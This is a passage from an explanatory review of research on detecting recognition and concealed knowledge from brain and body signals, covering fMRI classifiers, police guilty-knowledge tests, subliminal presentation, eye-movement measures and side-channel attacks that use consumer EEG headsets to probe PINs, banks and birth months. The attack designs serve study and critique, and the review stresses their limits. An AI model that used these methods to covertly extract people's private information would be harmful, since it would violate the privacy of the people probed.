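Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen across the whole brain, which follow neural activity by several seconds. Researchers can use it to test whether the brain keeps a record of having encountered something the person does not recognise. Rissman, Greely and Wagner did this in 2010, and this account follows the later review by Rissman and Murphy.

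Participants studied 200 faces for four seconds each. About an hour later, in a brain scanner, they saw the same faces mixed with 200 new ones and said whether they recognised each. About 70% of their answers were correct. The researchers trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort patterns, on brain activity from the trials people had answered correctly. It distinguished old faces that people had recognised from new faces they had correctly rejected with 83% accuracy, or 95% when the researchers counted only its most confident judgments. It needed only one showing of each face, and it worked about as well on people whose data it had not trained on.

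The scans were a good guide to whether a person felt they recognised a face, but a poor guide to whether they had seen it before. When people said they recognised a face, the classifier correctly identified whether they had seen it only 59% of the time. When they said a face was new, it did no better than chance at identifying whether they had studied it.

In a second experiment, participants saw old and new faces but only had to say whether each was male or female. The classifier's accuracy fell to chance. This matters for covert probing because an unaware person has no reason to search their memory when an item appears. However, participants probably remembered the faces only weakly, since they were strangers seen for a few seconds. A stolen object or a person's own name can produce a P300 even when the task does not ask about memory, so people may respond to more significant items with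 less deliberate effort.

Richer memories gave better results. In a 2016 study by Rissman and others, people wore a camera around their necks for three weeks. About a week later, they looked at short sequences of photographs from their own lives and other people's. In 91% of cases, the classifier distinguished events that participants correctly recognised as their own from other people's events that they correctly rejected. Memories from the start of the three weeks were as easy to detect as those from the end. Participants rarely mistook other people's events for their own, so the researchers could not test whether the classifier would tell such false memories from true ones.

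### What police use has shown

Japan's police use the test routinely and under good conditions. Ben-Shakhar reports that a typical examination has five questions, each asked five times, and records four bodily measures. The examiners have scientific training. They appear to work separately from the rest of the investigation and do not appear to use the test to extract confessions. Japanese criminal courts have accepted the results as evidence.

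This shows that a police force can run the test on a large scale, but not how often the results are right. When Ben-Shakhar wrote his review in 2012, the only two published field studies came from Israel. One used skin conductance alone and wrongly flagged 2% of innocent suspects but missed 42% of guilty ones. The other added breathing and wrongly flagged 5% of innocent suspects but missed 20% of guilty ones.

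The low rate of false alarms suggests that the crime details had not leaked in those cases. The misses may partly reflect poor procedure. The Israeli examiners asked an average of only about two questions and ran the test straight after a comparison-question test, when the suspects' responses may already have faded. With two questions of five options each, even a rule that requires the largest response on both probes would by chance fail 4% of people who don't know the crime details, so an examiner has little room to relax the rule to catch more guilty suspects.

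Field studies are hard because investigators can rarely establish guilt independently of the test. Researchers can use confessions, but a suspect may confess because of the test result, which makes the test look more accurate than it is.

Finding enough questions is a further obstacle. Podlesny estimated that the FBI could have used the test in only about 13% of the cases in which it used a polygraph, assuming that each test needs at least four questions. Ben-Shakhar doubts that this explains why Western police avoid the test, because Japanese police run thousands of tests a year.

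Investigators in India have used an EEG method called brain electrical oscillation signature profiling in hundreds of cases. The suspect listens to short sentences about the crime without responding. The method's developers say that it rarely produces a result wrongly indicating that someone experienced a crime, but Rissman and Murphy note that outside researchers have too little information to check this. In 2008, a judge relied heavily on such a test in a murder conviction, which a higher court soon overturned.

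### Why someone might recognise an item without having the knowledge

A positive result may be correct about recognition and still mislead the examiner about what the person knows or did. The most obvious cause is leaked details of the crime. In a 2014 experiment, Winograd and Rosenfeld told some participants that they were to steal a ring, but these participants never stole it. Their P300 test results were almost indistinguishable from those of participants who had.

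The problem also affects tests that use bodily measures instead of the P300. In experiments, informed innocent people responded like guilty ones when they took the test straight after the mock crime. After a delay, their responses were weaker because they had forgotten more of the details. Some researchers have asked "Did you kill him with a knife?" instead of "Was he killed with a knife?", so that an informed innocent person can truthfully answer "no". In one experiment, this reduced false alarms among informed innocent people, but only to 50%. A later study found no benefit.

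Peth and colleagues (2015) used brain scans to compare people who had planned and committed a mock theft, people who had only planned it, and people who had learned half of the details in a neutral context. The scans showed which individuals knew the details, but they also could not reliably show how those people had learned them.

Some evidence suggests that first-hand and second-hand memories differ in the brain. Chow and colleagues (2018) showed people photographs from their own and other people's lives, some of which they had previewed the day before. Activity in one network of brain regions better predicted whether a photograph came from the person's own life, while activity in another better predicted whether they had previewed it. An examiner would still need a reliable way to use this difference to judge one person's memory of one item.

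People can also falsely recognise something they have never encountered. Rissman and colleagues' classifier often treated a new face as familiar when the participant mistakenly felt it was. This kind of error is especially awkward for a prober because the person's honest answer would be wrong in the same way.

In other cases, the probe matters to the person for a reason unrelated to the question. Rissman and Murphy give the example of a murder committed with a baseball bat, where the examiner shows the bat alongside a tyre iron, a metal candlestick and a brick. An innocent suspect may respond to the bat because it is the only wooden object or the only piece of sports equipment, or because they played baseball as a child. A guilty person can also go undetected if the comparison items matter to them, for instance a burglar whom the police ask about a stolen ring but who also took some of the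 other jewellery on the list.

A negative result is even harder to interpret, because a culprit who was drunk, frightened or in a hurry, or who swept everything into a bag without looking, may not have noticed the details being tested. In 2001, lawyers for Terry Harrington, an American convicted of a murder committed 23 years earlier, presented one of Farwell's tests as evidence that he did not recognise important features of the crime. A second test suggested that he did recognise details of his alibi. But after so long, a guilty man might have forgotten some details of the crime, or never have noticed them. An Iowa judge admitted the evidence, but the higher court that freed Harrington did not rely on it.

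### When few people have the knowledge

The share of positive results that are correct depends on how many of the people tested have the knowledge. Suppose a company tests 1,000 employees to see who has learned about a secret project, and 10 of them have. The test has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it detects 80% of the people who know about the project, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it clears 90% of those who don't.

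- Of the 10 employees who know, the test flags 8.
- Of the 990 who don't, it flags 99.
- Of the 107 flagged employees, 8 know about the project, or about 7.5%.

This example assumes a more accurate test than the laboratory averages suggest. A sensitivity of 80% with a specificity of 90% requires a d of about 2.1. With the 2025 average of 1.59 and the same specificity, the test would detect about six of the ten employees who know about the project, and about 6% of the flagged employees would know about it.

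A quicker way to do the calculation is to divide the sensitivity by the false-alarm rate and multiply the result by the odds before the test. In the example, 80% divided by 10% is 8, so odds of 1 to 99 become 8 to 99. If other evidence already gives a suspect a 50% chance of being guilty, the odds before the test are 1 to 1, and a positive result raises them to 8 to 1, or 89%. Police who test one suspect can therefore learn a lot from a result that would mean little in a search of a whole workforce.

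When few of the people tested are guilty, a low false-alarm rate does more than a high detection rate to make a positive result reliable. If 1% were guilty, about 23% of the people flagged by the Israeli test that missed 42% of guilty suspects and wrongly flagged 2% of innocent ones would be guilty. For the test that missed 20% and wrongly flagged 5%, the figure would be about 14%.

Asking about several facts also helps if the errors are independent. Under the original assumptions, an employee who tests positive on two separate facts about the project has a 39% chance of knowing about it, and one who tests positive on three has an 84% chance. Chance fluctuations in a person's responses are roughly independent from one fact to the next, but errors caused by leaks are not, because an employee who read a newspaper article about the project could recognise all three facts without having seen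 a confidential document.

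## Does a recognised item produce a response if the person never consciously saw it?

In an ordinary concealed information test, people see or hear every item clearly. This is a problem for covert probing, because an unexplained list of surnames or weapons may arouse suspicion. Subliminal items would avoid the problem, but they are useful only if the body or brain still responds to them.

Some experiments suggest that it does, at least for a person's own name and similar details. The effect appears in averages over a group, and detecting recognition in one person is much harder. The highest detection rates come from displays at the fringe of awareness, where people miss most of the items and tend to notice the one they recognise.

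### Masks and rapid streams

A picture shown for a hundredth of a second can still be visible, because the visual system goes on processing it after it disappears. Researchers interrupt that processing by immediately showing another picture, called a mask, in the same place, a technique known as backward masking. Stone and Valentine (2004), in *Better the devil you know?*, showed faces for 17 milliseconds and then masked them with a jumble of facial features for 100 milliseconds. In their pilot tests, people consciously perceived a face on fewer than 1% of trials at 17 milliseconds, but on up to 10% at 33 milliseconds.

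Whether a person consciously sees a masked item depends mostly on the time between the start of the item and the start of the mask. An item shown for only 10 milliseconds can still be visible if the mask arrives late. Stone and Valentine doubt some earlier reports of unconscious face recognition because this interval exceeded 50 milliseconds, which may have been long enough for people to recognise some faces. One of these reports is *Covert face recognition in neurologically intact participants* (Morrison, Bruce and Burton, 2000), which found that people judged a name familiar more quickly after a glimpse of the same person's face, even when the glimpse seemed too brief for recognition.

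Rapid serial visual presentation hides items by showing about ten a second in the same place, so that each one masks the one before. Bowman, Filetti and colleagues (2013), in *Subliminal Salience Search Illustrated*, note that people can usually pick out one target from such a stream, for example a letter among digits, between 70% and 90% of the time. They can report few, if any, of the other items, but to find the target, the visual system must have processed most of those items well enough to reject them. Bowman and colleagues call the items subliminal in the limited sense that people cannot report them when the stream ends.

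### Checking that nobody saw the item

*Predictions from masked motion with and without obstacles* explains that to show an unseen item had an effect, researchers need to measure both the effect and the person's awareness. In a subjective test, they ask people whether they saw the item, or how clearly. The weakness of this method is that a person who glimpsed the item but wasn't sure may say "no". In an objective test, people must answer a question about the item even if they think they are guessing, for instance whether it was a name or a meaningless string of letters. If people do no better than chance, researchers conclude that they did not see the item.

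Researchers often express the result of an objective test as d′ ("d-prime"). They take the share of names a person calls names and the share of meaningless strings the person calls names, convert each to a position on the standard normal curve, and subtract the second from the first. Someone who calls 60% of the names and 50% of the strings "names" has a d′ of about 0.25. A d′ of zero means the person's answers contain no information about what was on the screen.

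Some experiments use both kinds of test. In *Hippocampus Is Place of Interaction between Unconscious and Conscious Memories*, researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any faces or words among the visual noise and excluded those who said yes. They then gave the rest two objective tests of 50 trials each.

A short objective test can easily miss weak awareness. In Stone and Valentine's first experiment, each person completed 40 two-choice trials, so they needed at least 26 correct answers to score significantly better than guessing. Someone who saw enough to choose correctly 60% of the time would score below 26 about 68% of the time, and so appear to have seen nothing.

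Selecting "unaware" people by their test scores can include people who saw something. Suppose 100 people can all see a little and would choose correctly 60% of the time on average. After a 40-trial test, about 13 of them will by chance have 20 or fewer correct answers, with an average score of about 47%. A researcher who keeps only those 13 has a group that appears to be guessing. If they respond more strongly to the probe, the researcher may conclude that they recognised it unconsciously. But their low scores were due to chance, and they would average about 60% if they took the test again.

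This is regression to the mean. People selected for an extreme score usually score closer to their true average the next time. In a real experiment, some participants would see nothing, which would make the error smaller, but the low scorers would still tend to see more than their scores suggest. Researchers can avoid the problem by analysing everyone and showing that the whole group is at chance, or by choosing participants using half of the awareness trials and testing their awareness on the other half.

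### Responses to personal items that people did not see

The most direct evidence comes from Maoz, Breska and Ben-Shakhar (2012), in *Orienting response elicitation by personally significant information under subliminal stimulus presentation*. They ran a concealed information test with masked autobiographical details and masked control items. Each item flashed up once in one version of the test and several times in the other. They used an objective test to verify that participants were unaware of the items. In both versions, skin conductance responses were significantly larger for the autobiographical details than for the control items.

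This result supports the idea that skin conductance reflects orienting, since people cannot try to hide an item they don't know they have seen. It is harder to reconcile with klein Selle and Ben-Shakhar's later argument that the size of the test's effect depends on voluntary orienting, because people cannot choose to attend to something they have not noticed. Both can be true if unseen items produce a weaker response. Maoz and colleagues found a difference between kinds of item across a group, which doesn't show how many individuals an examiner could correctly identify.

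Other researchers have found effects of unseen names on behaviour. In *Your Unconscious Knows Your Name*, Pfister, Pohl and colleagues (2012) had 24 people decide as fast as they could whether a string of capital letters was a name or a non-word. A masked item appeared for 30 milliseconds just before each string. Sometimes it was the participant's own name, and sometimes it was the name of another participant, who was shown the same two names. Each name was therefore personal for one participant and neutral for another, so differences in how the names looked could not explain the result.

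People recognised the visible names faster after a flash of their own name than after a flash of the other participant's name (p = 0.013). The other participant's name had no more effect than a non-word. People responded about as quickly after their own name as after the names they had practised throughout the experiment, with average response times of 558 and 556 milliseconds.

In the awareness test, the average d′ for a participant's own name was 0.03. Based on the reported statistics, the true average lay between about −0.1 and 0.2, and a d′ of 0.2 corresponds to only 54% correct answers. Pfister and colleagues kept all 24 people in this analysis, so regression to the mean is not a concern. The participants did not know that their own names would appear, which makes the experiment closer to covert probing than most.

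There is similar evidence for a person's own face. In *Unconscious Detection of One’s Own Image*, 18 people saw their own face on one side of the screen and someone else's on the other. When the faces were masked, participants could not consciously identify them, but their brains still produced the N2pc, a wave that marks a shift of attention to one side.

These findings may not extend to the facts that a prober would want to know. Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2018) list several studies that report unconscious priority for information about oneself, but the examples are people's own faces and names. Pfister and colleagues suspect that one's own name belongs to a small set of items that the brain always processes for meaning. An experiment with sounds is consistent with this. In *Further characterization of "subject's own name (SON) negativity"*, Tateuchi, Itoh and Nakada (2015) had people spend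 40 minutes listening for an unfamiliar name, then played it among nine new names while they tried to ignore the sounds and play a video game. The learned name did not produce the early brain response that a person's own name does, and earlier work had found that a parent's name doesn't either.

### Failures and alternative explanations

Stone, Valentine and Davis (2001), in *Face recognition and emotional valence*, measured skin conductance while people looked at famous and unfamiliar faces. The famous faces produced larger and more frequent responses when shown for 220 milliseconds, but not when shown for 17 milliseconds. The researchers found no evidence that people detect familiarity outside awareness.

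In the same experiment, skin responses at 17 milliseconds were larger for celebrities whom participants considered good than for those they considered evil. According to Stone and Valentine, responses to good celebrities tended to be larger than those to strangers, and responses to evil ones tended to be smaller. If this pattern is real, a prober who compares average responses to briefly flashed familiar and unfamiliar faces could find no difference, even though the person's nervous system had distinguished them.

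In 2004, Stone and Valentine tested this idea with choices instead of skin responses. They flashed a famous and an unfamiliar face side by side for 17 milliseconds and asked people to guess which side the famous face was on. In the first experiment, 27 people chose the celebrities they considered evil only 44% of the time and chose those they considered good at chance. In the second, 20 people chose the celebrities they disliked 43% of the time and those they liked 52% of the time.

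This design deals well with the problem of proving that people saw nothing. Anyone who consciously recognised a disliked celebrity would have chosen that face, as instructed, so awareness would push scores above 50% rather than below. But the evidence from the first experiment is weak. The difference between good and evil faces was significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. In the second experiment, the researchers excluded one participant who chose too many famous faces. The same choices served as both the awareness test and the result, so the exclusion lowered the group's average, though by less than a percentage point unless that person scored above 70%.

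A face can also stand out for reasons other than familiarity. Celebrities are often good-looking, so *Covert detection of attractiveness among the neurologically intact* (2008) varied both attractiveness and fame in a test of skin responses to faces shown too briefly to recognise. The paper notes that several earlier studies had found larger responses to familiar faces under such conditions. Researchers disagree even about emotional expressions, which are simpler than identity. Tsikandilakis, Chapman and Peirce describe a heated debate over whether masked emotional faces change skin conductance and heart rate at all.

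The effects of masked words also fade quickly. In *Three Cognitive Markers of Unconscious Semantic Activation*, Greenwald, Draine and Abrams (1996) found that a masked word influenced people's judgment of a second word only if the second followed within about 100 milliseconds, and that it had no effect on the next pair of words. A prober could still average many recordings to reduce noise, but repeated flashes might not strengthen the person's response.

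The positive and negative results may differ because of the items used. Maoz and colleagues used details from participants' own lives, while Stone and colleagues used celebrities, who presumably mattered less to participants. Most private facts probably fall between the two in personal importance.

### Attention matters even when the item is visible

Even an item that stays on the screen long enough to read may have no effect if the person is attending to something else. Gronau, Cohen and Ben-Shakhar (2003), in *Dissociations of Personally Significant and Task-Relevant Distractors*, asked people to respond to a colour in the middle of the screen and ignore a word. When the word was also in the middle, personally significant words slowed responses and produced larger skin responses than neutral words did. When the word was off to the side, both effects largely disappeared. Words related to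 the task still interfered from the side, so people could process words there.

Breska, Israel and colleagues (2011) controlled attention more directly in *Personally-significant information affects performance only within the focus of attention*. People searched for a target in a display where one item was brighter than the rest. In some blocks, the bright item was a good clue to the target's location, so people learned to look there first. In these blocks, personal names slowed the search and raised skin responses only when the name was the bright item. When brightness was uninformative, personal names interfered slightly wherever they were, perhaps because people spread their attention more widely.

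These results seem to conflict with the experience of hearing one's own name across a noisy room. In a 1959 study that Gronau and colleagues review, about a third of people noticed their own name in a message they were ignoring. In another study, people judged the lengths of two lines while an unexpected word appeared. When the word was their own name, 87% identified it, compared with 65% when it was another person's name. Gronau and colleagues point out that the visual studies with such results put the word where people were looking. In the 1959 study, people's attention may have wandered to the message they were supposed to ignore.

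Their review also describes an experiment in which people reported red names and ignored white ones. They reported their own name more often than other names when it was red (67% against 57%). Their own name did not distract them when it was white, as they reported 56% of the red names when it was present and 57% when it was absent.

This is consistent with Maoz and colleagues, because attention and awareness differ. A person can attend to the spot where a masked word appears without becoming aware of it, and can also ignore a legible word. Avneon and Lamy, in *Reexamining unconscious response priming*, found that hidden items had larger effects when people attended to the moment at which they appeared and when the items were relevant to the task. A prober would therefore do better to put the items where the person is looking and make them relevant to the person's task. By contrast, a name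 in an advertisement at the edge of a page would probably have little effect.

### Tests at the fringe of awareness

Bowman and colleagues designed their test for people who hide their identity. Fifteen students crossed out the names of people they knew well, then each chose a fake name. They watched streams of 15 names at 133 milliseconds each. Each stream contained one critical name, which was the student's real name, the fake name or one of two irrelevant names. After every stream, the computer asked, "Did you see your name?" The students had to answer "yes" only if they had seen the fake name.

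Each critical name appeared in 50 streams. To decide whether a student recognised the real name, the researchers pooled the brain recordings for that name with those for an irrelevant name. They then split the pool at random into two sets 1,000 times, measuring the difference between the sets each time. The p-value was the share of these random differences that exceeded the actual difference between the recordings for the two names.

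The researchers did this for an early wave at two places on the scalp and for the later part of the P300, called the P3b, at a third. They combined the three p-values into one score with Fisher's method,

F = −2 ln(p₁ × p₂ × p₃),

and compared that score with the scores from the same random divisions.

All 15 students had a combined p-value below 0.05, so the detection rate was 100% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Combining the waves helped because the students differed in which wave showed recognition. One student's P3b was no larger for the real name than for an irrelevant one (4.2 against 4.3 microvolts), but the early wave at the front of the head was much larger for the real name (10.0 against 3.0).

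Fifteen successes out of 15 are compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 18%. The false-alarm rate comes from the students' own recordings of filler names, because everyone has a name, so nobody could serve as a naive participant. The task also favoured detection, because the students were searching for a name and the computer kept asking whether they had seen "your name", which made their real names relevant to the task. Gronau and colleagues' results suggest that such relevance helps.

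Bowman's group has since used the method with other items. According to Rosenzweig and Bonneh, the group found that people became aware of famous faces in a rapid stream but not of unfamiliar ones. Chen, Mathôt and Akyürek (2026) report in *Subtle Gaze and Pupil Dynamics* that the EEG version is also highly effective with famous names and online identities, which are closer to the information a covert prober might want.

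### Tiny eye movements

Rosenzweig and Bonneh (2019), in *Familiarity revealed by involuntary eye movements on the fringe of awareness*, looked for signs of recognition in eye movements instead of brain activity. Even when people stare at a dot, their eyes make about one or two tiny involuntary jumps a second, called microsaccades. These jumps pause when a stimulus appears and then resume.

The researchers showed 19 people eight faces in random order, one of them familiar, at a rate of one a second. Each face appeared briefly before two colourful pictures masked it. On average, the first jump after the pause came 73 milliseconds later for the familiar face than for the others. The difference was statistically significant in 14 of the 19 people individually. The mask seems to have been important, because preliminary tests with six people and no mask gave inconsistent results.

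*Concealed information revealed by involuntary eye movements on the fringe of awareness* (Rosenzweig and Bonneh, 2020) describes the follow-up, a mock terrorism experiment. Thirteen volunteers each secretly chose one of eight public figures as a terrorist target and spent about 20 minutes learning about him from videos and text. Another 12 volunteers learned nothing. Everyone then watched about 25 minutes of slideshows with the faces, surnames and home cities of all eight men, plus a separate slideshow that included a face everyone knew.

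Each item appeared for 10 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen for 60 milliseconds and two masks for 50 milliseconds each. The first mask began 70 milliseconds after the item appeared, which is longer than the interval that made Stone and Valentine doubt the earlier studies. The volunteers only had to look at a dot and pay attention.

To identify each volunteer's target, the researchers compared the pattern of eye movements after each of the eight options. They looked for the option whose pattern differed most from the other seven and was most similar to the same person's response to the well-known face. This picked out the correct target for all 13 volunteers. Guessing would have identified one or two. Other versions of the analysis did less well:

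| What the analysis used | Targets identified |
|---|---|
| All items, compared with the other options and the well-known face | 13 of 13 |
| All items, compared with the other options only | 11 of 13 |
| Total eye movement instead of microsaccades | 10 of 13 |
| All items, compared with the well-known face only | 9 of 13 |
| Pupil size instead of microsaccades | 9 of 13 |
| Faces only | 7 of 13 |
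| Surnames and cities only | 6 of 13 |

Every version did far better than chance, so the eyes clearly contained information about the target. The perfect score is less certain. Rosenzweig and Bonneh developed part of the analysis after collecting the data and acknowledge that they may have fitted it to these volunteers. For example, they gave the comparison with the well-known face a weight of 0.75, and with a weight of 1 they would have missed one target. However, each of them had first identified all 13 targets by looking at the graphs, without knowing the right answers.

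Identifying the target is also easier than telling whether a person has one, because the first task assumes that exactly one of the eight options is familiar. When the researchers knew which target to look for, they separated the 13 volunteers from the 12 who had learned nothing with an AUC of 0.98. However, five of the 12 uninformed volunteers used a different model of monitor because of equipment problems, which could have contributed to the difference between the groups.

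The equipment was also far better than anything in an ordinary home. The eye tracker recorded 500 times a second, and a chin and forehead rest kept the head still. Rosenzweig and Bonneh expect later versions to work without the headrest, but they did not test this.

The direction of the effect depends on the display. In *Face familiarity revealed by fixational eye movements and fixation-related potentials* (Kadosh and Bonneh, 2022), 15 people looked freely at large faces for four seconds each. The pause in their microsaccades was shorter for the familiar face, the opposite of the masked result, so a prober who looked for longer pauses would pick the wrong face. Comparing each person's responses with their response to something they are known to recognise, as in the terrorism experiment, reduces this risk only if the comparison uses the same kind of display.

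Other groups have had less success using eye measurements to detect recognition. Chen and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people watched a rapid stream of faces that sometimes included a personally familiar one. Pupil size revealed recognition in only 22.6% of participants, and microsaccades and blinks were not good enough to use.

In their own 2026 study, they tried to improve on this by making the faces move. A new face appeared in the middle of the screen every 300 milliseconds and drifted left or right for 600 milliseconds. One in 13 faces was the critical one, which could be a photograph of the participant's mother or father. In the first experiment, 29 students had to keep their eyes on a central dot unless a face of the opposite sex to the others appeared, which they had to follow. In the second, participants could move their eyes freely and pressed a key instead.

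The speed at which the pupils widened revealed recognition in 55.2% of people in the first experiment, where they had to stop themselves from following the faces, and in 33.3% in the second. Gaze direction added little. Chen and colleagues had expected the first experiment to give the better result, because holding back an eye movement takes mental effort, which widens the pupils. These participants were not hiding anything, and the faces were visible for much longer than in the experiments with masks or rapid streams. The pupil measure still missed almost half of the people in the first experiment, even with a parent's face as the probe, which suggests that the choice of signal can matter more than the length of exposure.

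### Being unseen or being detectable

Bowman and colleagues' explanation for their success is also the main difficulty for covert probing. They propose that the brain compares each item in the stream with stored templates of things that matter to the person. Attention strengthens an item that matches, which usually pushes it into awareness. On their account, the P300 marks the item's entry into awareness. Items that people do not see, including targets they miss, produce no P300.

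If this is right, a P300 test detects recognition because the person notices the item. Shortening the exposure until nobody notices it would also remove the response that made the test accurate. Lengthening the exposure would bring back the response, but also the risk that the person notices.

Rosenzweig and Bonneh think the same thing happens in their method, with familiar items breaking through the masks more often than unfamiliar ones. They did not check awareness during the terrorism experiment, but in 2019 they had asked a separate group to rate the visibility of the masked faces. On average, the group rated the faces "barely visible", but everyone in it reported seeing the familiar face, even though the researchers had given them no hint of what to expect.

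The students in Bowman and colleagues' study could not provide this kind of evidence, because they were told to answer "no" when they saw their real names. They said "yes" after at most three of the 50 streams that contained their real name, which shows that they followed instructions but not whether they noticed the name.

Studies of hearing give similar results. *Are They Calling My Name?* describes an experiment in which people listened to one story and ignored another that contained their own name. The name produced a P300 and control words did not, and all but one person said afterwards that they had noticed their name. In the video game experiment by Tateuchi and colleagues, the learned name produced a late brain wave in the people who noticed it.

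*Unconscious perception of one's own name modulates amplitude of the P3B* (Doradzińska, Wójcik and colleagues, 2020) provides the strongest evidence against a strict trade-off between hiding an item from awareness and getting a P300 from it. According to Science in Poland, the researchers showed people their own names for 32 milliseconds and masked them. The participants could not say that they had seen their names, but their brains still produced the P3b, which many researchers had treated as a sign of consciousness. If other laboratories confirm this, a prober could in principle detect a P300 to an unseen item, but the method would still have to work in individuals and for items less special than a person's own name.

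Brain tests usually show each item 20 to 40 times, and every repetition gives the person another chance to notice it. Based on Stone and Valentine's pilot figures, if a person has a 1% chance of noticing each 17-millisecond flash, and the flashes are independent, the chance of noticing at least one in 40 is about 33% (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). At 33 milliseconds, with a 10% chance per flash, it is over 98%. The figures for a recognised item would probably be higher, since people notice familiar items more easily. The same calculation applies to images hidden in what headset users are watching.

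Skin conductance avoids some of this. Maoz and colleagues found a response even when the masked item was flashed only once. But skin responses need 20-second gaps between items, so a prober could show only about three items a minute.

A person who notices a familiar item may still not realise they are being tested. In an ordinary concealed information test, the row of similar alternatives reveals the test's purpose. At the fringe of awareness, the irrelevant items mostly stay hidden, so the person may see only a familiar name or face in a rapid series of images and think nothing of it. That is more plausible for a bank's logo, which people see everywhere, than for their own name fifty times in an hour. Rosenzweig and Bonneh suggest that their method could keep its purpose hidden because it asks no questions and sets no task. Their volunteers knew they were in an experiment, though, and those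 who had just studied a target may have worked out why his face was on the screen.

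## Has anyone covertly probed computer users for private facts?

Several research groups have tried, always in laboratories with volunteers. They have shown that a headset made for video games can help a program narrow down a fact such as someone's month of birth, if the person sees the test items clearly and has just read a question about them. It is much less certain that a program can do this with images people don't notice. The main evidence comes from one experiment, whose result has simpler explanations than subliminal recognition.

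Most of this work uses a brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that turns brain signals into instructions for a computer. By 2012, companies such as Emotiv and NeuroSky were selling EEG headsets for a few hundred dollars and running app stores where outside developers offered games. Martinovic, Davies and colleagues pointed out in *On the Feasibility of Side-Channel Attacks with Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2012) that these apps could read the raw EEG signal and control what appeared on the screen, which is nearly all a concealed information test needs.

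### Visible images and a gaming headset

Martinovic and colleagues tested 28 computer science students, each wearing a 14-electrode Emotiv headset. The students knew that the experiment concerned the privacy of gaming headsets, but not what the researchers were looking for. They began with a common calibration task, counting how often one digit appeared in a random series. The researchers used the recordings to train a classifier to recognize each student's response to a meaningful item.

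The researchers then ran six tests of about 90 seconds each. Images of the possible answers appeared for 250 milliseconds at a time, long enough to see clearly. The classifier ranked the answers by how closely the brain responses to them resembled those to the counted digit.

| Fact | What drew the student's attention to it | Correct on first guess | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First digit of a PIN | Knowing they would have to enter it later | About 20% | Roughly 10–20% |
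| Bank, from pictures of debit cards | A question on the screen | About 20% | Roughly 10–20% |
| Bank, from pictures of cash machines | A question on the screen | 20–30% | Roughly 10–20% |
| Which of 11 faces they knew | A question on the screen | About 20% | Roughly 10–20% |
| Area of residence | Counting how often it appeared | About 30% | 32% |
| Month of birth | A question on the screen | Almost 60% | 43% |

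The last column measures uncertainty as entropy. With K equally likely answers, the uncertainty is log₂ K bits, so 12 possible birth months give 3.58 bits. To find out how much remained, the researchers counted how often the correct answer came first in the classifier's ranking, how often it came second, and so on. If p_k is the share of students whose correct answer came in position k, the remaining uncertainty is

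H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k.

For birth months, a 43% reduction in entropy leaves about 2.0 bits, which is like guessing among four months instead of twelve. For a PIN digit, a 20% reduction is like guessing among six digits instead of ten.

The smaller reductions are weaker evidence than they look, because even a classifier that ranked ten answers at random would seem to reduce the uncertainty by about 7% in a sample of 28. This happens because 28 results can't spread evenly over ten positions. The first guesses for the PIN digit are also weak evidence. They were right 20% of the time, or for about six of the 28 students. Random guessing would get about three right on average, and six or more between 5% and 6% of the time. The birth month result is far too strong to be luck.

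That difference makes sense because the students had known their birth months all their lives but had memorised an invented PIN for the experiment, as the researchers did not want to collect real ones. The test on area of residence probably did well because the students were counting the correct answer, and counting any item increases the P300 it produces.

The bank test failed at first because Martinovic and colleagues showed the logos of well-known banks. The students recognised all of them, so their own bank's logo did not stand out. Many everyday brands make poor test items for the same reason. Pictures of cash machines and cards worked somewhat better, presumably because people know their own bank's best.

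These tests were not very covert. A game that asks for the name of your bank and then flashes bank cards for a minute and a half would make most people suspicious. In *Privacy-Preserving Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a review of privacy attacks, Xia, Duch and colleagues (2024) judge the method theoretically significant but easy to detect, because it needs the user's active cooperation.

Martinovic and colleagues also tried calibrating without the counting task. They trained a classifier on the faces test, assuming that every student would recognise Barack Obama, then US president, and none of the ten strangers. This classifier and a version trained on the counted digits reduced the uncertainty by 7% to 18%, so the weakest results are no better than chance.

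The headset may have lowered the detection rates, because its electrodes sit mostly towards the front of the head, while the P300 is strongest further back. Better hardware could improve the rates, but it would not make the questions on the screen less conspicuous.

### How many times must a program show a PIN?

Lange, Massart and colleagues (2018), in *Side-channel attacks against the human brain*, asked what it would take to recover a whole PIN. Eight people each supplied the four-digit code they used most often in daily life. The researchers mixed each person's code with five random ones and showed each of the six 150 times, for half a second each time. They recorded brain activity with a 32-electrode laboratory cap.

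When the researchers had first trained a model on a person's responses to real and random codes, they could identify that person's PIN after showing each code 5 to 10 times for people with the clearest responses, and 30 to 40 times for those with the weakest. Without that training, they needed hundreds of showings. However, an attacker would already have to know the person's PIN to train a model this way. Models trained on one person and used on another failed for most pairs. A model trained on everyone else's data did better, yielding some usable information for five of the seven people it was tried on.

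For the eighth person, the model gave a false alarm, ranking one of the five random codes above their real PIN. The person told the researchers afterwards that this code also happened to mean something to them.

The number of possible codes is a bigger obstacle. There are 10,000 four-digit PINs, and Lange and colleagues showed about one code a second. At that rate, showing every code ten times would take about 28 hours, and 40 times would take more than four days. Testing one digit at a time would be much quicker, but every digit is familiar, and the students in Martinovic and colleagues' study may have responded to their own digit mainly because they expected to have to enter it.

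To get around this, Lange and colleagues suggest showing about ten codes to each of about 1,000 users. On average, one of those users would see their own PIN. But the other 9,999 or so codes would be wrong, and if only 1% of them produced a false alarm, the attacker would have about 100 wrong PINs for each correct one. *Side-Channel Attacks Against the Human Brain*, an earlier, shorter version of the paper by Lange, Massart and colleagues, concludes that PIN extraction "may not be a very critical threat". It describes questions with fewer possible answers as more worrying, such as whether someone recognises a relative's face among strangers.

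### Hidden faces in a Chaplin film

In *Using EEG-Based BCI Devices to Subliminally Probe for Private Information*, Frank, Hwu and colleagues (2013) tried to make the earlier method inconspicuous by hiding the images in a film. The team included several of the 2012 researchers. They released a long version of the paper in 2013, and a shorter one appeared at a privacy workshop in 2017.

The analysis included 27 computer science students. They knew the researchers would record their EEG, but nobody told them about the hidden images. This makes the experiment closer to covert probing than almost all research on concealed information.

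The students first counted how often the number 1 appeared among the numbers from 0 to 10. They then watched 15 minutes of Charlie Chaplin's *The Gold Rush*, a flickering black-and-white film that the researchers chose to help hide the images. Every five seconds, a picture appeared in one corner for 13.3 milliseconds, a single frame on their monitor. Of the 180 pictures, 45 were a portrait of Obama and 135 were an unrecognisable blurred face.

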